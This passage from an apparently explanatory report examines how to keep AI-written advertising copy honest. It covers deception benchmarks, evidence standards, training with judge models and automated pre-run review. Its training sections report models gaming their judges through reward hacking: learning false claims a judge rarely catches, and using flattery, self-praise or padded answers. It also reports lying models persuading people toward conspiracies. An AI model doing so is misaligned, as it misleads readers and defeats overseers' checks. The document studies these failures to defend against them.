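Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception in language models and found that all of them tested fabrication, but only nine tested omission. Three touched on pragmatic distortion, and none focused on it. They explain that a test for omission must specify what the model should have mentioned, while a test for distortion must judge what readers would infer. A copywriting model could therefore do very well on most of these benchmarks and still write the laboratory line.

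Their remedy is to give each test of factual claims parallel versions that check for missing facts and misleading framing. A product record makes this easier for advertising than for most other writing, because the tester knows what the model could have included. The tester can give the model Noctary's record, ask for an ad that mentions the free trial, and check whether the ad also mentions the $6.

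The taxonomy also leaves out people who see an ad in a feed. Shi and colleagues distinguish three audiences that a model can deceive: its developers, its evaluators and the users who interact with it. A benchmark built around the user would test whether the model was honest with the advertiser. A model could pass by telling the advertiser that it made up a customer, even if the ad presents that customer to readers as real.

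The specification also doesn't address why a model produced a misleading line, which matters for fixing it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a model wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information, it may have learned to agree with what users seem to believe, or it may be pursuing an objective that the user's false belief would advance. A better product record would help with missing information but probably not with the other two causes.

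### Truth or evidence

Readers care whether a claim is true, but a model and its checker can only compare it with the record. Requiring support in the record blocks some true claims, such as the silicone watch case in El and Zou's experiment, if the case really was silicone. The advertiser can make such a claim allowable by adding the manufacturer's specification to the record. If the rule required only truth, the checker would have to guess, and it would tend to accept whatever sounded plausible, as the model did when it wrote the claim.

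The record can also support a false claim if it contains an error or a forged document. A model may have learned something in training that contradicts the record, for instance that regulators have banned an ingredient. The model's own information may be out of date too, so it shouldn't silently trust either source. It should withhold the claim, tell the advertiser about the conflict and ask for better evidence.

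### Whether the landing page counts as evidence

Many systems check copy against the landing page because every ad has one and software can read it. But the advertiser writes the landing page too. If Noctary's page claims that the app beats its rivals, an ad that repeats the claim matches the page but still has no evidence behind it. The problem gets worse when a model has also written the page, because a claim it made up there can be treated as evidence for the next ad.

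A workable compromise is to accept the landing page for facts that the seller decides and require other evidence for the rest. Noctary's maker sets the price, the length of the trial and the closing date of the offer, so a current page is good evidence of them, though it doesn't show that the offer will really end. The maker doesn't decide how accurate the app is or whether people sleep better, so for those claims the record should contain the original test report, including who paid for the test, how many people took part and what the testers measured. The ad should always match the landing page, since a reader who finds different terms after clicking has been misled even if the evidence was good.

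### The sentence or what readers take from it

Checking only the literal sentence takes less work, and two checkers are more likely to agree. But a literal check would pass the laboratory line, because a laboratory did test the app and "Wake up rested" isn't a statement.

Kraft once advertised the calcium in its cheese slices and said each slice was made from five ounces of milk. This was true, but about 30% of the calcium was lost in processing. The FTC found that the ads implied a slice contained as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in *Kraft v. FTC* (1992).

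Researchers usually measure what readers take from an ad with a *copy test*. They show the ad to people from its intended audience and first ask an open question, such as what the ad told them about the app. They then ask about particular beliefs, with "it didn't say" and "don't know" among the possible answers. A control group sees the same ad with only the suspect wording changed, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the wording from guesses and from beliefs people already held about sleep apps.

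For Noctary, the control ad might replace "Wake up rested" with "See how you slept". Suppose 300 people see each version, and 34% of those who see the original think the laboratory found that the app improves sleep, compared with 12% in the control group. The wording then accounts for 22 percentage points. The standard error is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 300 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 300) ≈ 3.3 points

so the true figure is probably between about 15 and 29 points. American courts have often accepted a net figure of 15 to 20% as evidence that an ad misleads. A developer has to choose a threshold as well, and no statistical formula can choose it, because the decision depends on how bad it is for a fifth of readers to hold this particular false belief.

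A developer can survey people about phrases and arrangements that recur in a model's ads and write the results into the specification, since nobody can survey hundreds of people about each of the thousands of ads a model writes in a day. If several surveys show that people read "tested in a laboratory" next to a benefit as a claim that the laboratory found the benefit, the specification can treat it as that claim. Checkers can then apply a fixed reading instead of their own interpretation. The readings need retesting for new audiences, since people who know how sleep studies work may understand the phrase differently.

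### One standard or stricter ones for some claims

The specification can stay the same for every ad while the amount of evidence needed to support a claim varies. OpenAI took a similar approach to uncertainty in 2025, asking its models to be more cautious where a wrong answer could do serious damage.

A claim that a product improves health should be supported by a study that compares users with similar people who didn't use it. Copy that cites an investment's past return should also state the fees and the risk of loss, because many readers will otherwise expect the same return again. When the copy is aimed at children, both the evidence required and the reader's interpretation change. An adult takes "shoes that make you fly" as puffery, but a five-year-old may believe it, so the line counts as a claim in C(y, A) and fails the honesty requirement.

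The stricter standard should be applied claim by claim rather than by product category. "Helps you sleep better" needs a controlled study, while "Get a chart of your night" needs only ordinary evidence, even in the same ad. If the category decided the standard, Noctary's maker would naturally prefer to call it a gadget, though it falls somewhere between a gadget and a health product. Treating every line as a health claim would be just as unhelpful, since nobody needs a clinical study to show that the app costs $6 a month. When checkers can't agree whether a line is about health, they should use the stricter standard, because the seller can usually reword the line.

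### Whether strict rules favour dishonest rivals

A seller could reasonably object that an honesty requirement helps competitors who ignore it. If Noctary's maker can't write "Helps you sleep better" and a rival can, the rival may get more clicks, and the delivery system will then show its ad more often. The provider of a strict model has the same worry, because advertisers can switch to a more permissive one.

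Readers may not correct this on their own. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued either for or against it. Models allowed to lie could move belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative, and reported more trust in AI after talking to it. Conversations about conspiracies are only indirect evidence about ads, but these results give reason to doubt that honest copy will persuade better just because it is honest.

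One reply is that a good product may lose very little by being advertised honestly. Alibaba's click-trained titles put verifiable details first and still beat the human-written ones, and in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. However, falsely advertising a product as "half price" could still win sales that the truth wouldn't.

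Requiring accuracy also does the most harm to cases that depend on falsehoods. When Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracies. In advertising, the requirement would hurt sellers of poor products more than sellers of good ones, as it should.

Some good products have no evidence yet. A large company can pay for a laboratory study, but a two-person company with an equally good app may not be able to, so a strict rule that claims need support lets the large company make claims that its small rival can't. This seems minor for me-too products, but it is a real disadvantage for a new entrant, and developers can only reduce it. They can accept cheaper evidence for claims that would do little harm if wrong, and train the model to find the most appealing claim that the existing evidence supports. For example, Noctary's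 maker can show the chart in its advertising even though it can't promise better sleep.

The rule's effect also depends on who adopts it. If only one provider does, advertisers who want to exaggerate can switch to another. If an ad platform applies the rule to every ad it carries, whoever wrote the copy, no advertiser on that platform gains an advantage by switching models. The law already holds rival advertisers to much the same standard, although enforcement is slow and patchy.

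Competition alone is unlikely to lead providers to the right level of strictness. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI justifies giving developers broad latitude partly by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will lose out in an open market. That reasoning works when the rules bind and affect the same person. In advertising, the advertiser chooses the model but a false claim harms the reader, so a provider loses business much faster when its rules are too strict for advertisers than when they are too lax for readers.

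## Building honesty into training

A developer can get the writing model to follow a written specification in several ways. The loosest is to put the requirement in the prompt. A stricter way is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a text fails the requirement. Stricter still, the developer can limit the share of texts that may fail and have training adjust the penalty until the model stays within the limit. The strictest is to discard failing texts before scoring the rest for clicks. All of these except the prompt need a judge model, and the writing model also learns the judge's mistakes.

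### Telling the model to be honest

Instructing a model to be truthful is easy, but it doesn't guarantee truthful copy. El and Zou told their models to stay true to the product description, and some pitches still contained invented details.

While developing *Interactor*, its system for writing search ad descriptions, the Chinese search company Baidu tried a much more detailed prompt that gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the full written rules and examples. Only 56.4% of the resulting descriptions were faithful, meaning that a judge model found support on the landing page for every specific claim and brand name. Asking Gemini to criticise and revise its own drafts raised the figure to 58.9%. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true.

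Developers can also search for better prompts automatically. *CAPO* (2026) used a language model to rewrite AI agents' prompts, and measured how well the agents did their tasks and how often they broke certain limits. Searches that combined these measurements with fixed weights failed to keep the agents within the limits across domains. *CAPO* succeeded by adjusting the weight on each limit according to how far the agents were from meeting it. But a better prompt doesn't change the reward used in training, so if the developer later trains the model on clicks, text that ignores the prompt's instructions can still score well.

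### Adding a penalty to the reward

*RELATE*, another Baidu system, formally seeks the text with the highest click-through conversion rate (CTCVR) among those that meet minimum standards of quality and diversity. But in training, Baidu's engineers "softened" the minimums into terms of a single reward, so a text can make up for lower quality with a higher CTCVR.

Two of the quality terms concern honesty. The correctness term penalises factual errors and violations of common knowledge. The risk-control term penalises exaggerated or misleading claims, based on past violations and a judgment of the text's meaning. It also adds a penalty for each blacklisted word, but word lists are easy to get around, for example by replacing a blacklisted "unbeatable" with "nobody sells it for less".

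The engineers added the rewards one at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps. "Semantic quality" combines correctness, relevance and risk control.

| Rewards used | Semantic quality | Predicted CTCVR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and format | 0.881 | 0.128% |
| The same, plus predicted CTCVR | 0.658 | 0.450% |
| The same, plus diversity | 0.621 | 0.320% |
| The same, plus correctness, relevance and risk control | 0.935 | 0.184% |
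| The full system, which applies some penalties to individual words | 0.939 | 0.203% |

Rewarding conversions made the texts worse, and restoring their quality lowered the predicted CTCVR by more than 40%. The table can't show how much of this drop came from removing false claims, because the quality score also includes relevance.

In live traffic, *RELATE* raised CTCVR by 9.19% over an older production model. A model trained only to imitate successful ads had already achieved a 5.25% gain, so reinforcement learning added a little under 4% if the two figures are comparable.

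*RELATE* measures violations by the share of texts that pass the platform's automated compliance screening. That share was 73.0% for the oldest model, 82.7% for the imitation model and 93.98% for *RELATE*. The increase shows that the model learned to avoid what the screening system rejects, but not how many of the ads that passed were true or free of pressure. The paper presents "Seize the Critical Window for Vision Correction", a title aimed at parents of short-sighted children, as an improvement.

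A penalty lowers the reward for a text the judge rejects. If enough people click on that text, it can still receive a higher reward than an honest one.

### A judge that explains its objections

*Interactor* also adds several rewards together, but its judges give reasons. The writing model usually starts by looking up background knowledge with Baidu's search engine, then drafts a description. One judge checks whether the draft includes relevant knowledge, and another compares its claims with the landing page. If the draft fails, the model receives a written explanation, for instance that "free shipping" doesn't appear on the page, and revises the text. The whole process takes at most three turns, which usually leaves room for one revision. The reward for the final text is

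r = w_K × K + w_L × L + w_CTR × CTR

K is 1 if the text passes the knowledge check and 0 if it fails, and L works the same way for the landing-page check. CTR is the click-through rate that another model predicts. Baidu set the weights to 1, 2 and 5, apparently in that order.

| Method | Faithfulness | Predicted CTR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba's preference tuning | 0.634 | 7.8% |
| DIVER, a reinforcement learning method for ad headlines | 0.724 | 11.0% |
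| Baidu's previous system, which writes one draft | 0.726 | 12.3% |
| *Interactor* | 0.872 | 12.4% |

The first two methods were built for titles, so their results on longer descriptions aren't very informative. Baidu's previous system is a fairer comparison because it used the same search engine and rewards. Compared with it, *Interactor* raised faithfulness by almost 15 percentage points with no visible drop in predicted clicks.

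The written feedback seems to have caused the improvement. When the engineers kept the repeated turns but gave the model only a pass or fail result, which doesn't show which phrase to remove, faithfulness was 0.706, slightly worse than with a single draft. Choosing the better half of 20 drafts from an imitation-trained model gave 0.711. In *Interactor* itself, texts from the second-to-last turn scored 0.798 for faithfulness and 12.5% for predicted CTR. The last turn raised faithfulness by a large amount and lowered predicted CTR by a tenth of a percentage point.

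About 13% of the final texts still failed the landing-page check, and a text that passes can repeat a false claim from the page. A different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the faithfulness scores, but it used the same written rules as the judge in training, so the evaluation would also miss anything the rules don't cover.

Baidu's own example seems to contain such a mistake. The first draft of an ad for electric pianos offered free shipping and a limited-time discount. The judge flagged the free shipping, and the model replaced it with door-to-door delivery, which the landing page mentions. The final text still offers "limited-time discounts", although the page, as printed in the paper, mentions no discount.

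In the online test, which covered more than 60 million impressions, ad revenue rose 0.74% (95% confidence interval 0.13% to 1.40%), so the increase was probably real. A separate filter screens the texts before they run and deletes 4.3% of those about health each day. But 14% of health texts in the test set failed the faithfulness check, so some unsupported health claims probably pass the filter unless the live texts are much better than those in the test.

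### When a false claim still pays

A short calculation shows when a weighted reward favours lying. Leave out the knowledge term, and suppose that an honest text has a predicted CTR of c and always passes the judge. Adding a false claim raises the predicted CTR by Δ, and the judge catches the claim with probability q. The average rewards are

honest text: w_CTR × c + w_honesty

text with the false claim: w_CTR × (c + Δ) + w_honesty × (1 − q)

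The second is larger when

w_CTR × Δ > w_honesty × q

Suppose the reward gives clicks a weight of 10 and honesty a weight of 1. If a false claim raises predicted CTR by 2 percentage points and the judge catches it 10% of the time, the claim gains 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 and loses 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 on average, so training will favour it.

*Interactor*'s weights are much safer. A gain of 2 percentage points adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 to the reward, and failing the landing-page check subtracts 2, so the claim raises the expected reward only if q, the judge's chance of catching that particular kind of claim, is below 5%. A judge that performs well on average can still fall below that threshold, because it may detect nearly all invented prices but almost no invented discounts. If it never detects them, q is zero and no honesty weight is large enough to discourage them.

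False alarms also weaken the penalty. If the judge fails honest texts with probability f, the false claim lowers the expected reward by only w_honesty × (q − f).

Training may also apply different weights from the ones a developer sets. *Interactor* writes eight texts for each request and scores each one relative to the others, as many current methods do. These methods usually subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose all eight texts pass both judges, seven have a predicted CTR of 12%, and the eighth reaches 14% with a false claim that the judges missed. Its relative score is 2.65, the same as if it had been the only text to pass the honesty check and the texts had otherwise been equal. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small advantage in predicted clicks count as much as passing the honesty check.

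*MO-GRPO* (2025) found that training on several rewards can improve one at the expense of the others when developers just add them up. It proposes rescaling each reward according to how much it varies. This evens out the rewards' influence, but a developer who wants honesty to come first needs it to have more influence than the other rewards.

### Limiting the share of texts that may fail

A developer can set a limit, such as no more than 1% of texts failing, and let training find the penalty that achieves it instead of guessing the penalty. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) introduced this approach for chat assistants. It used a reward model trained on which answers people found more helpful, and a separate cost model trained on which answers were more harmful and whether each was safe.

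For advertising copy, let F be the share of texts that the judge fails and d the share that the developer allows. Training maximises the response reward minus λ × F, where λ is a multiplier that the system updates as it goes:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (F − d))

The step size η controls how quickly the penalty λ changes. If λ is 2, η is 10, the limit is 1% and 6% of texts currently fail, the new λ is 2 + 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 2.5. The penalty grows while too many texts fail and shrinks once the failure rate falls below the limit.

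Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one goal but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. That drop can't be attributed to the multiplier alone, because the researchers also collected new prompts that provoked harmful answers and trained on those.

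The researchers' approach of asking raters separate questions would also suit advertising. Their raters agreed with one another 69.00% of the time about helpfulness and 66.53% about safety, but only 61.65% when asked for one overall preference. Someone comparing two ads could say which is more appealing and, separately, whether the product record supports each one.

Dai and colleagues started with the requirement that every answer be harmless, but replaced it with a limit on average harmfulness because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a rule on every possible answer. Very harmless answers can then offset harmful ones. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this by counting each violation as 1 and everything else as 0, so the limit is the allowed rate of violations.

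Failures can still cluster in one product category. If supplements make up 1% of requests, a model could mislead readers in every supplement ad and stay within an overall failure limit of 1%. Developers can set separate limits for health, finance and children's products, but they need enough texts from each category in every round of training to measure its failure rate.

A model may also fail to meet a limit that the developer sets. Girgis and colleagues trained a driving model to satisfy each of three safety rules 99% of the time, but it stayed within the drivable area in only 92.8% of a difficult set of real driving scenes. They also found that multipliers work better if training standardises each reward separately before weighting it, because otherwise changing one multiplier alters the effective weights of all the others.

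Later methods try to strengthen the guarantee or simplify training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, a successor that replaces the limit on the average with one that holds with high statistical confidence. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades reward against cost during generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost in a batch exceeds the threshold, so there is no multiplier to tune.

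All of these methods depend on the failures that the judge detects. Suppose 5% of ads contain invented discounts that the judge never flags, and it flags another 0.9% as misleading for other reasons. The measured failure rate is below the 1% limit, so the multiplier shrinks, even though 5.9% of the ads are misleading.

### Discarding failing texts before scoring clicks

The strictest option is to count clicks only for texts that pass the honesty check, so popularity cannot make up for a failed check.

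Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of rule in *GDPO* on mathematics problems, where they wanted answers that were both correct and short. Shortness was easier to learn, and halving its weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the length limit. Counting shortness only when the answer was correct worked better. Accuracy on problems from the AIME competition rose from 53.1% to 57.7% with their training method, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. An advertiser should expect a similar trade-off, with more honesty and somewhat fewer clicks.

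A text rejected by the filter loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned, so the filter isn't necessarily the strongest deterrent. The next table uses an assumed predicted CTR of 12% for an honest text and 14% for the same text with a false claim.

| Reward | The false claim pays if the judge catches it less often than |
| --- | --- |
| Weights of 10 for clicks and 1 for honesty, added together | 20% |
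| Clicks only, counted if the text passes | 14% |
| Weights of 5 for clicks and 2 for honesty, added together | 5% |
| The same weights of 5 and 2, with clicks counted only if the text passes | 3.7% |

A filter with no separate reward for honesty is weaker here than the simple sum in *Interactor*. Combining the filter with the sum is better than using either alone, and it adds no work because the judge has to read the text anyway.

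A strict filter can also leave the model with too little to learn from. If only 10% of drafts about a difficult product pass, all eight drafts in a group will fail about 43% of the time. Every draft then gets the same score, and the model learns nothing, even from a draft that needed only one word changed. In the driving experiment by Girgis and colleagues, training with a reward that fell to zero after any serious violation lowered the model's overall score from 0.651 to 0.612, whereas training with adjustable penalties raised it from 0.651 to 0.774. Written feedback like *Interactor*'s is one way around this problem, since it helps the model turn a failing draft into a passing one.

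### How training finds the judge's blind spots

A judge's random mistakes mostly slow training down, but mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because the judge rewards every text that exploits the pattern and the model learns to write more texts like it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured reward hacking on medical and scientific questions. A judge model scored each answer against a list of criteria, and three stronger models later checked its decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited early in training were rejected by all three stronger models, rising to 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

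Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted a statement when only part of it met the criterion, treated something the answer only implied as stated, or accepted an answer that was only on the right general topic. A judge of advertising copy could easily do the same. For the sleep app Noctary, it might find the laboratory test in the product record and approve "laboratory-tested to improve sleep", although the record supports only "laboratory-tested".

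Mahmoud and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Baidu uses as its judge. It wrongly credited 37% of the medical criteria and 31% of the scientific ones. Comparing a short ad with a landing page is probably easier, and Baidu reports that its judge agreed with people on more than 80% of 200 texts. Still, up to a fifth of the judge's decisions could be wrong, and *Interactor* uses those decisions in training.

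Even an accurate judge applies only the criteria it is given. After a model was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, the three checking models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the criteria. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model's answers had become longer, more complete and less accurate. A specification for ads that mostly lists what to mention would risk the same result, which is one reason to check for misleading omissions and unsupported claims separately.

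Models can also satisfy an honesty reward in useless ways. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained models with five published methods for improving factuality. On a common benchmark, none was significantly better overall than the model without this training. One method rewarded any claim supported by evidence, and 36% of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant. Another produced one-word answers to questions that needed long answers. These methods concern facts a model remembers, so they are an imperfect guide to copy written from a product record. Rewarding clicks should discourage empty copy, which is a good reason to keep some measure of reader response in training.

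Judge models also have biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and long-windedness among the ways models raise their scores. Self-praise such as "every claim independently verified" would add another false claim to an ad.

### Closing the blind spots and what it costs

Blind spots in a judge are easiest to look for before training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw in a judge a small mathematics model would exploit first. For each kind of bad answer, they multiplied how often the model already produced it by how often the judge accepted it. The highest product identified the first flaw exploited in all 12 main runs where the model exploited one. The researchers had taught the model these bad answers beforehand, so the prediction may be less reliable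 for habits that models pick up on their own.

Suppose 5% of drafts contain an invented discount and the judge passes 60% of them, while 0.1% contain an invented award and the judge passes 95%. The judge then wrongly rewards invented discounts in 3% of all drafts and invented awards in about 0.1%, so the developer should fix its handling of discounts first, even though it is worse at spotting invented awards. Someone has to collect and label false claims for this audit, and repeat it, because Lyu and colleagues found that a second flaw sometimes replaced the first.

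A team can measure q by planting known false claims in honest texts and counting how many the judge catches. With *Interactor*'s weights, any kind of claim that adds 2 percentage points to predicted CTR and that the judge catches less than 5% of the time needs attention before training begins. If the judge catches it 1% of the time, the honesty weight would have to rise from 2 to more than 10. A weight that large penalizes false alarms heavily, so the model may start to avoid true claims that the judge tends to wrongly flag. The test also covers only the kinds of falsehood that the team thought to plant.

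A better judge helps with claims that nobody anticipated. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weaker judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one, but the stronger one was substantially more expensive to run. Costs grow quickly, since a single pass through 100,000 requests, with eight texts per request and two drafts per text, takes 1.6 million judgments.

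Developers can save money by using the cheaper judge for training and a stronger one, from a different model family, to check a sample every so often. If the training judge's scores keep rising after the second judge's have levelled off, training should stop. The second judge must never supply the reward, and a team that keeps adjusting its training to raise the second judge's scores will gradually lose it as an independent check.

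Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They have the model write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without them. The gap between the two likelihoods shrinks as long as training is teaching the model to meet the criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking roughly when real quality peaked, while the training reward kept rising. A developer can use this sign to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which false claims the model has learned.

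People still need to check some of the texts against the product record. A random sample will be mostly harmless copy, so it is probably better to read the texts that passed the judge and gained the most predicted clicks over earlier drafts for the same product. Many of these will simply be good ads, but a false claim that training rewards should turn up among them sooner.

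## Checking copy before it runs

Even a well-trained model writes some misleading copy, so each text needs a check before it runs. People can't read everything that a large platform's advertisers produce, but a judge model can do most of the checking and pass the doubtful cases to a person.

### One ad, step by step

Suppose a model writes this ad for Noctary, the invented sleep app: "Lab-tested and accurate to within 30 minutes. Join by December 31 for $4 a month. Don't lose another night." The product record shows that the app came within 30 minutes of the laboratory's measurement for 51 of 60 people, and that the price rises to $6 a month after the first year.

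1. List the explicit claims. The judge copies every factual claim from the text, picture and button, in the ad's exact words. If it tidies a claim into "was accurate to within 30 minutes in a test", it has made the claim easier to support. It may also skip phrases that seem too vague to check, such as the "high-quality materials" in El and Zou's watch-case ad.

2. Infer the implied claims. The judge lists what a typical reader would believe after seeing the ad. It should do this before it sees the product record, because readers haven't seen the record either. Here many would conclude that the price stays at $4 and that the app helps people sleep. A judge can read too literally and miss these, or find implications that no shopper would draw. Fixed readings based on surveys of real readers reduce both mistakes.

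3. Match each claim to the record. As in the before-and-after test, the judge marks each claim as supported, contradicted or absent, but here it also quotes the evidence. "Accurate to within 30 minutes" fails because the app missed that range for nine people. The judge then goes through the facts that every record must contain, such as renewal terms, and asks whether the ad leaves readers believing something else. That catches the missing $6. The typical error is to accept evidence that is only on the same topic.

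4. Test for pressure. The judge looks for deadlines, scarcity, popularity and shaming, and compares them with current prices, stock and orders. The December deadline is real. "Don't lose another night" fails, since a reader who knew that the app only measures sleep would have no reason to hurry. A word list makes mistakes both ways here, because it flags honest deadlines and misses lines like this one.

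5. Decide. A text with a clear failure goes back to the writing model or the advertiser with the reason. A text that passes gets an expiry date, in this case December 31. If the judge's answer is unreadable, the software must not treat it as a pass.

6. Log the evidence. The log should contain the exact ad, the evidence for each claim, and the versions of the record, judge and prompt. A common mistake is to keep only the verdict. If Noctary's price changes, the company then can't find the ads that mention the old one.

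7. Send doubtful cases to a person. These include conflicting evidence, disputed implications and high-risk products. The reviewer should see the claim and the evidence before the judge's verdict, which could otherwise sway them.

Matching claims to evidence needs the most detailed rules. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), on scientific claims, tells its judges to check numbers, units, conditions, comparisons and qualifiers. *TRACE* (2026), on product catalogues, adds rules for awkward evidence. If a claim cites the catalogue and the catalogue doesn't support it, the judge must fail the claim and may not search the web for better evidence. A conflict between sources about the exact product makes a claim uncertain. Evidence about a similar variant leaves a claim unverified and, in advertising, copy with an unverified claim shouldn't run.

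Wrong details can be easy to overlook. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a shopping assistant described licorice twists as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue called them chewy. It got full marks for the task because it put the right products in the cart, and only a separate check of its claims found the error. *Shopping Companion* (2026) has a more worrying case. A customer with a toddler and a cat asked for a lizard repellent, and the assistant called one "100% safe for humans and pets". The listed attributes included "Eco-Friendly" but nothing about safety, so a judge that treats eco-friendly and safe as the same thing would pass the claim.

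### Why about half the flags are wrong

Suppose that 2.3% of 10,000 texts are misleading, roughly the share that the judge flagged for El and Zou's untrained Llama model. Suppose also that a judge catches 80% of the misleading texts and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading | 184 | 46 | 230 |
| Good | 195 | 9,575 | 9,770 |
| Total | 379 | 9,621 | 10,000 |

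Slightly more than half of the flags are false alarms, because good texts outnumber misleading ones by more than 40 to 1. A platform therefore shouldn't punish an advertiser based on a flag alone.

The flagged share, 3.8%, also overstates the problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest handles this for content that breaks its rules. When false alarms are too common to ignore, they apply a standard correction:

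true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

Here r is the share of violations the judge catches, and f is the share of good texts it wrongly flags. In the example, (3.79% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) gives back 2.3%.

### How well automated review works

Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, tested a two-stage review at Capital One, an American bank. The first stage takes a list of 460 requirements and selects the 50 most likely to apply to a marketing email. In the second, a small language model reasons about whether the email breaks each of the 50. A typical requirement is that an ad for an account with a temporarily waived fee must say when the fee begins.

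The first stage found 89% of the relevant requirements, so the second would not check the other 11%. The best second-stage model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, was right 66.5% of the time on a test set where guessing would score 50%. It caught 74% of the violations, and 64% of its flags were right, which implies it wrongly flagged 41% of the compliant emails. If the two stages make unrelated mistakes, the whole review would catch about 66% of violations.

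Accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. When they rewarded correct verdicts and proper formatting, the model was 54.7% accurate. Accuracy was 66.5% when they replaced the reward for correct verdicts with one for explanations that resembled reference explanations. But language models created the test data, including the "correct" answers, so the scores may not carry over to real emails. Purpura and colleagues expect larger models to do better and want people to supervise the system.

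Checking a text against many requirements also makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of the requirements a text met, and its errors were independent, an email that met all 50 of its requirements would get at least one flag 64% of the time. A team should therefore measure false alarms per text.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system from Meta that compares ads with their landing pages. One model summarises the ad and the page, and another decides from the summaries whether the ad misleads. The system caught 93% of misleading ads and wrongly flagged 19% of good ones. A single large model without the system's training wrongly flagged 48%. However, under the published prompt, a link counts as misleading only if the page has a different central topic, offer or intent. The Noctary ad would probably pass, since it leads to a page about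 Noctary.

Two Chinese companies, Tencent and Kuaishou, have published results for checking video ads. *RAVEN* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tencent's system found 80% of exaggerated marketing, and that 85% of its flags were correct. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou's system caught 96% of risky ads, up from 58% for the model it was built on. The Kuaishou system's false-alarm rate is unclear, because one figure puts the share of harmless ads it recognised at 98.6% and another puts it at 78.1%.

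The next table applies the published rates to the same 10,000 texts.

| Judge | Misleading texts found, of 230 | False alarms, of 9,770 good texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 184 | 195 |
| Purpura and colleagues, second stage | 170 | about 4,000 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 215 | about 1,900 |
| Yang and colleagues | 221 | about 140 or about 2,100 |

The systems check for different things, so the table is not a ranking. There would probably be fewer false alarms in practice, because some of the tests used compliant texts that were unusually difficult to judge. Purpura and colleagues, for instance, made many of their compliant emails by repairing ones that broke a rule. But a high score on a test set full of violations is weak evidence of how well a judge will do when violations are rare. The published rates suggest that misleading ads made up about 77% of Meta's weighted test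 set, which is why 94% of the flags there were correct.

### Whether the judge's reasons can be trusted

A reviewer needs to know why the judge flagged a text. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) removed labels such as "#ad" from 1,143 Instagram posts, then asked small models whether each post was advertising and had them justify their answers under the Dutch advertising code. The best F1 score, which combines the share of ads found with the share of flags that were right, was 0.93 out of 1. A much simpler program based on word counts scored 0.88. The models scored more than 0.1 lower on 95 posts that the human experts had disagreed on or been unsure about.

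Two assistants with legal training then looked for errors in the explanations from two of the models.

| Error | Share of explanations |
| --- | --- |
| No rule cited | 28.6% |
| Unclear citation | 20.7% |
| Rule misinterpreted | 8.6% |
| Wrong detail taken as a sign of advertising | 7.4% |
| Invented citation | 2.6% |
| Invented detail about the post | 2.4% |
| Reasoning that contradicts the verdict | 0.2% |

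Most of the missing citations came from prompts that named the codes without including their text. When the researchers supplied the text, the explanations' average helpfulness rose from about 3.3 to more than 4 out of 5, but the verdicts didn't consistently become more accurate. A better-looking explanation may therefore persuade a human reviewer to accept a wrong verdict. A senior legal scholar who read four of the explanations compared them to the work of a weak first-year law student.

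A judge that cites a product record when checking an ad's claims could make the same mistakes, even though deciding whether a post is an ad is a different task. Ordinary software can catch some of them by checking that every passage the judge quotes appears in the record, but it can't tell whether the passage supports the claim.

### Thresholds, staffing and high-risk products

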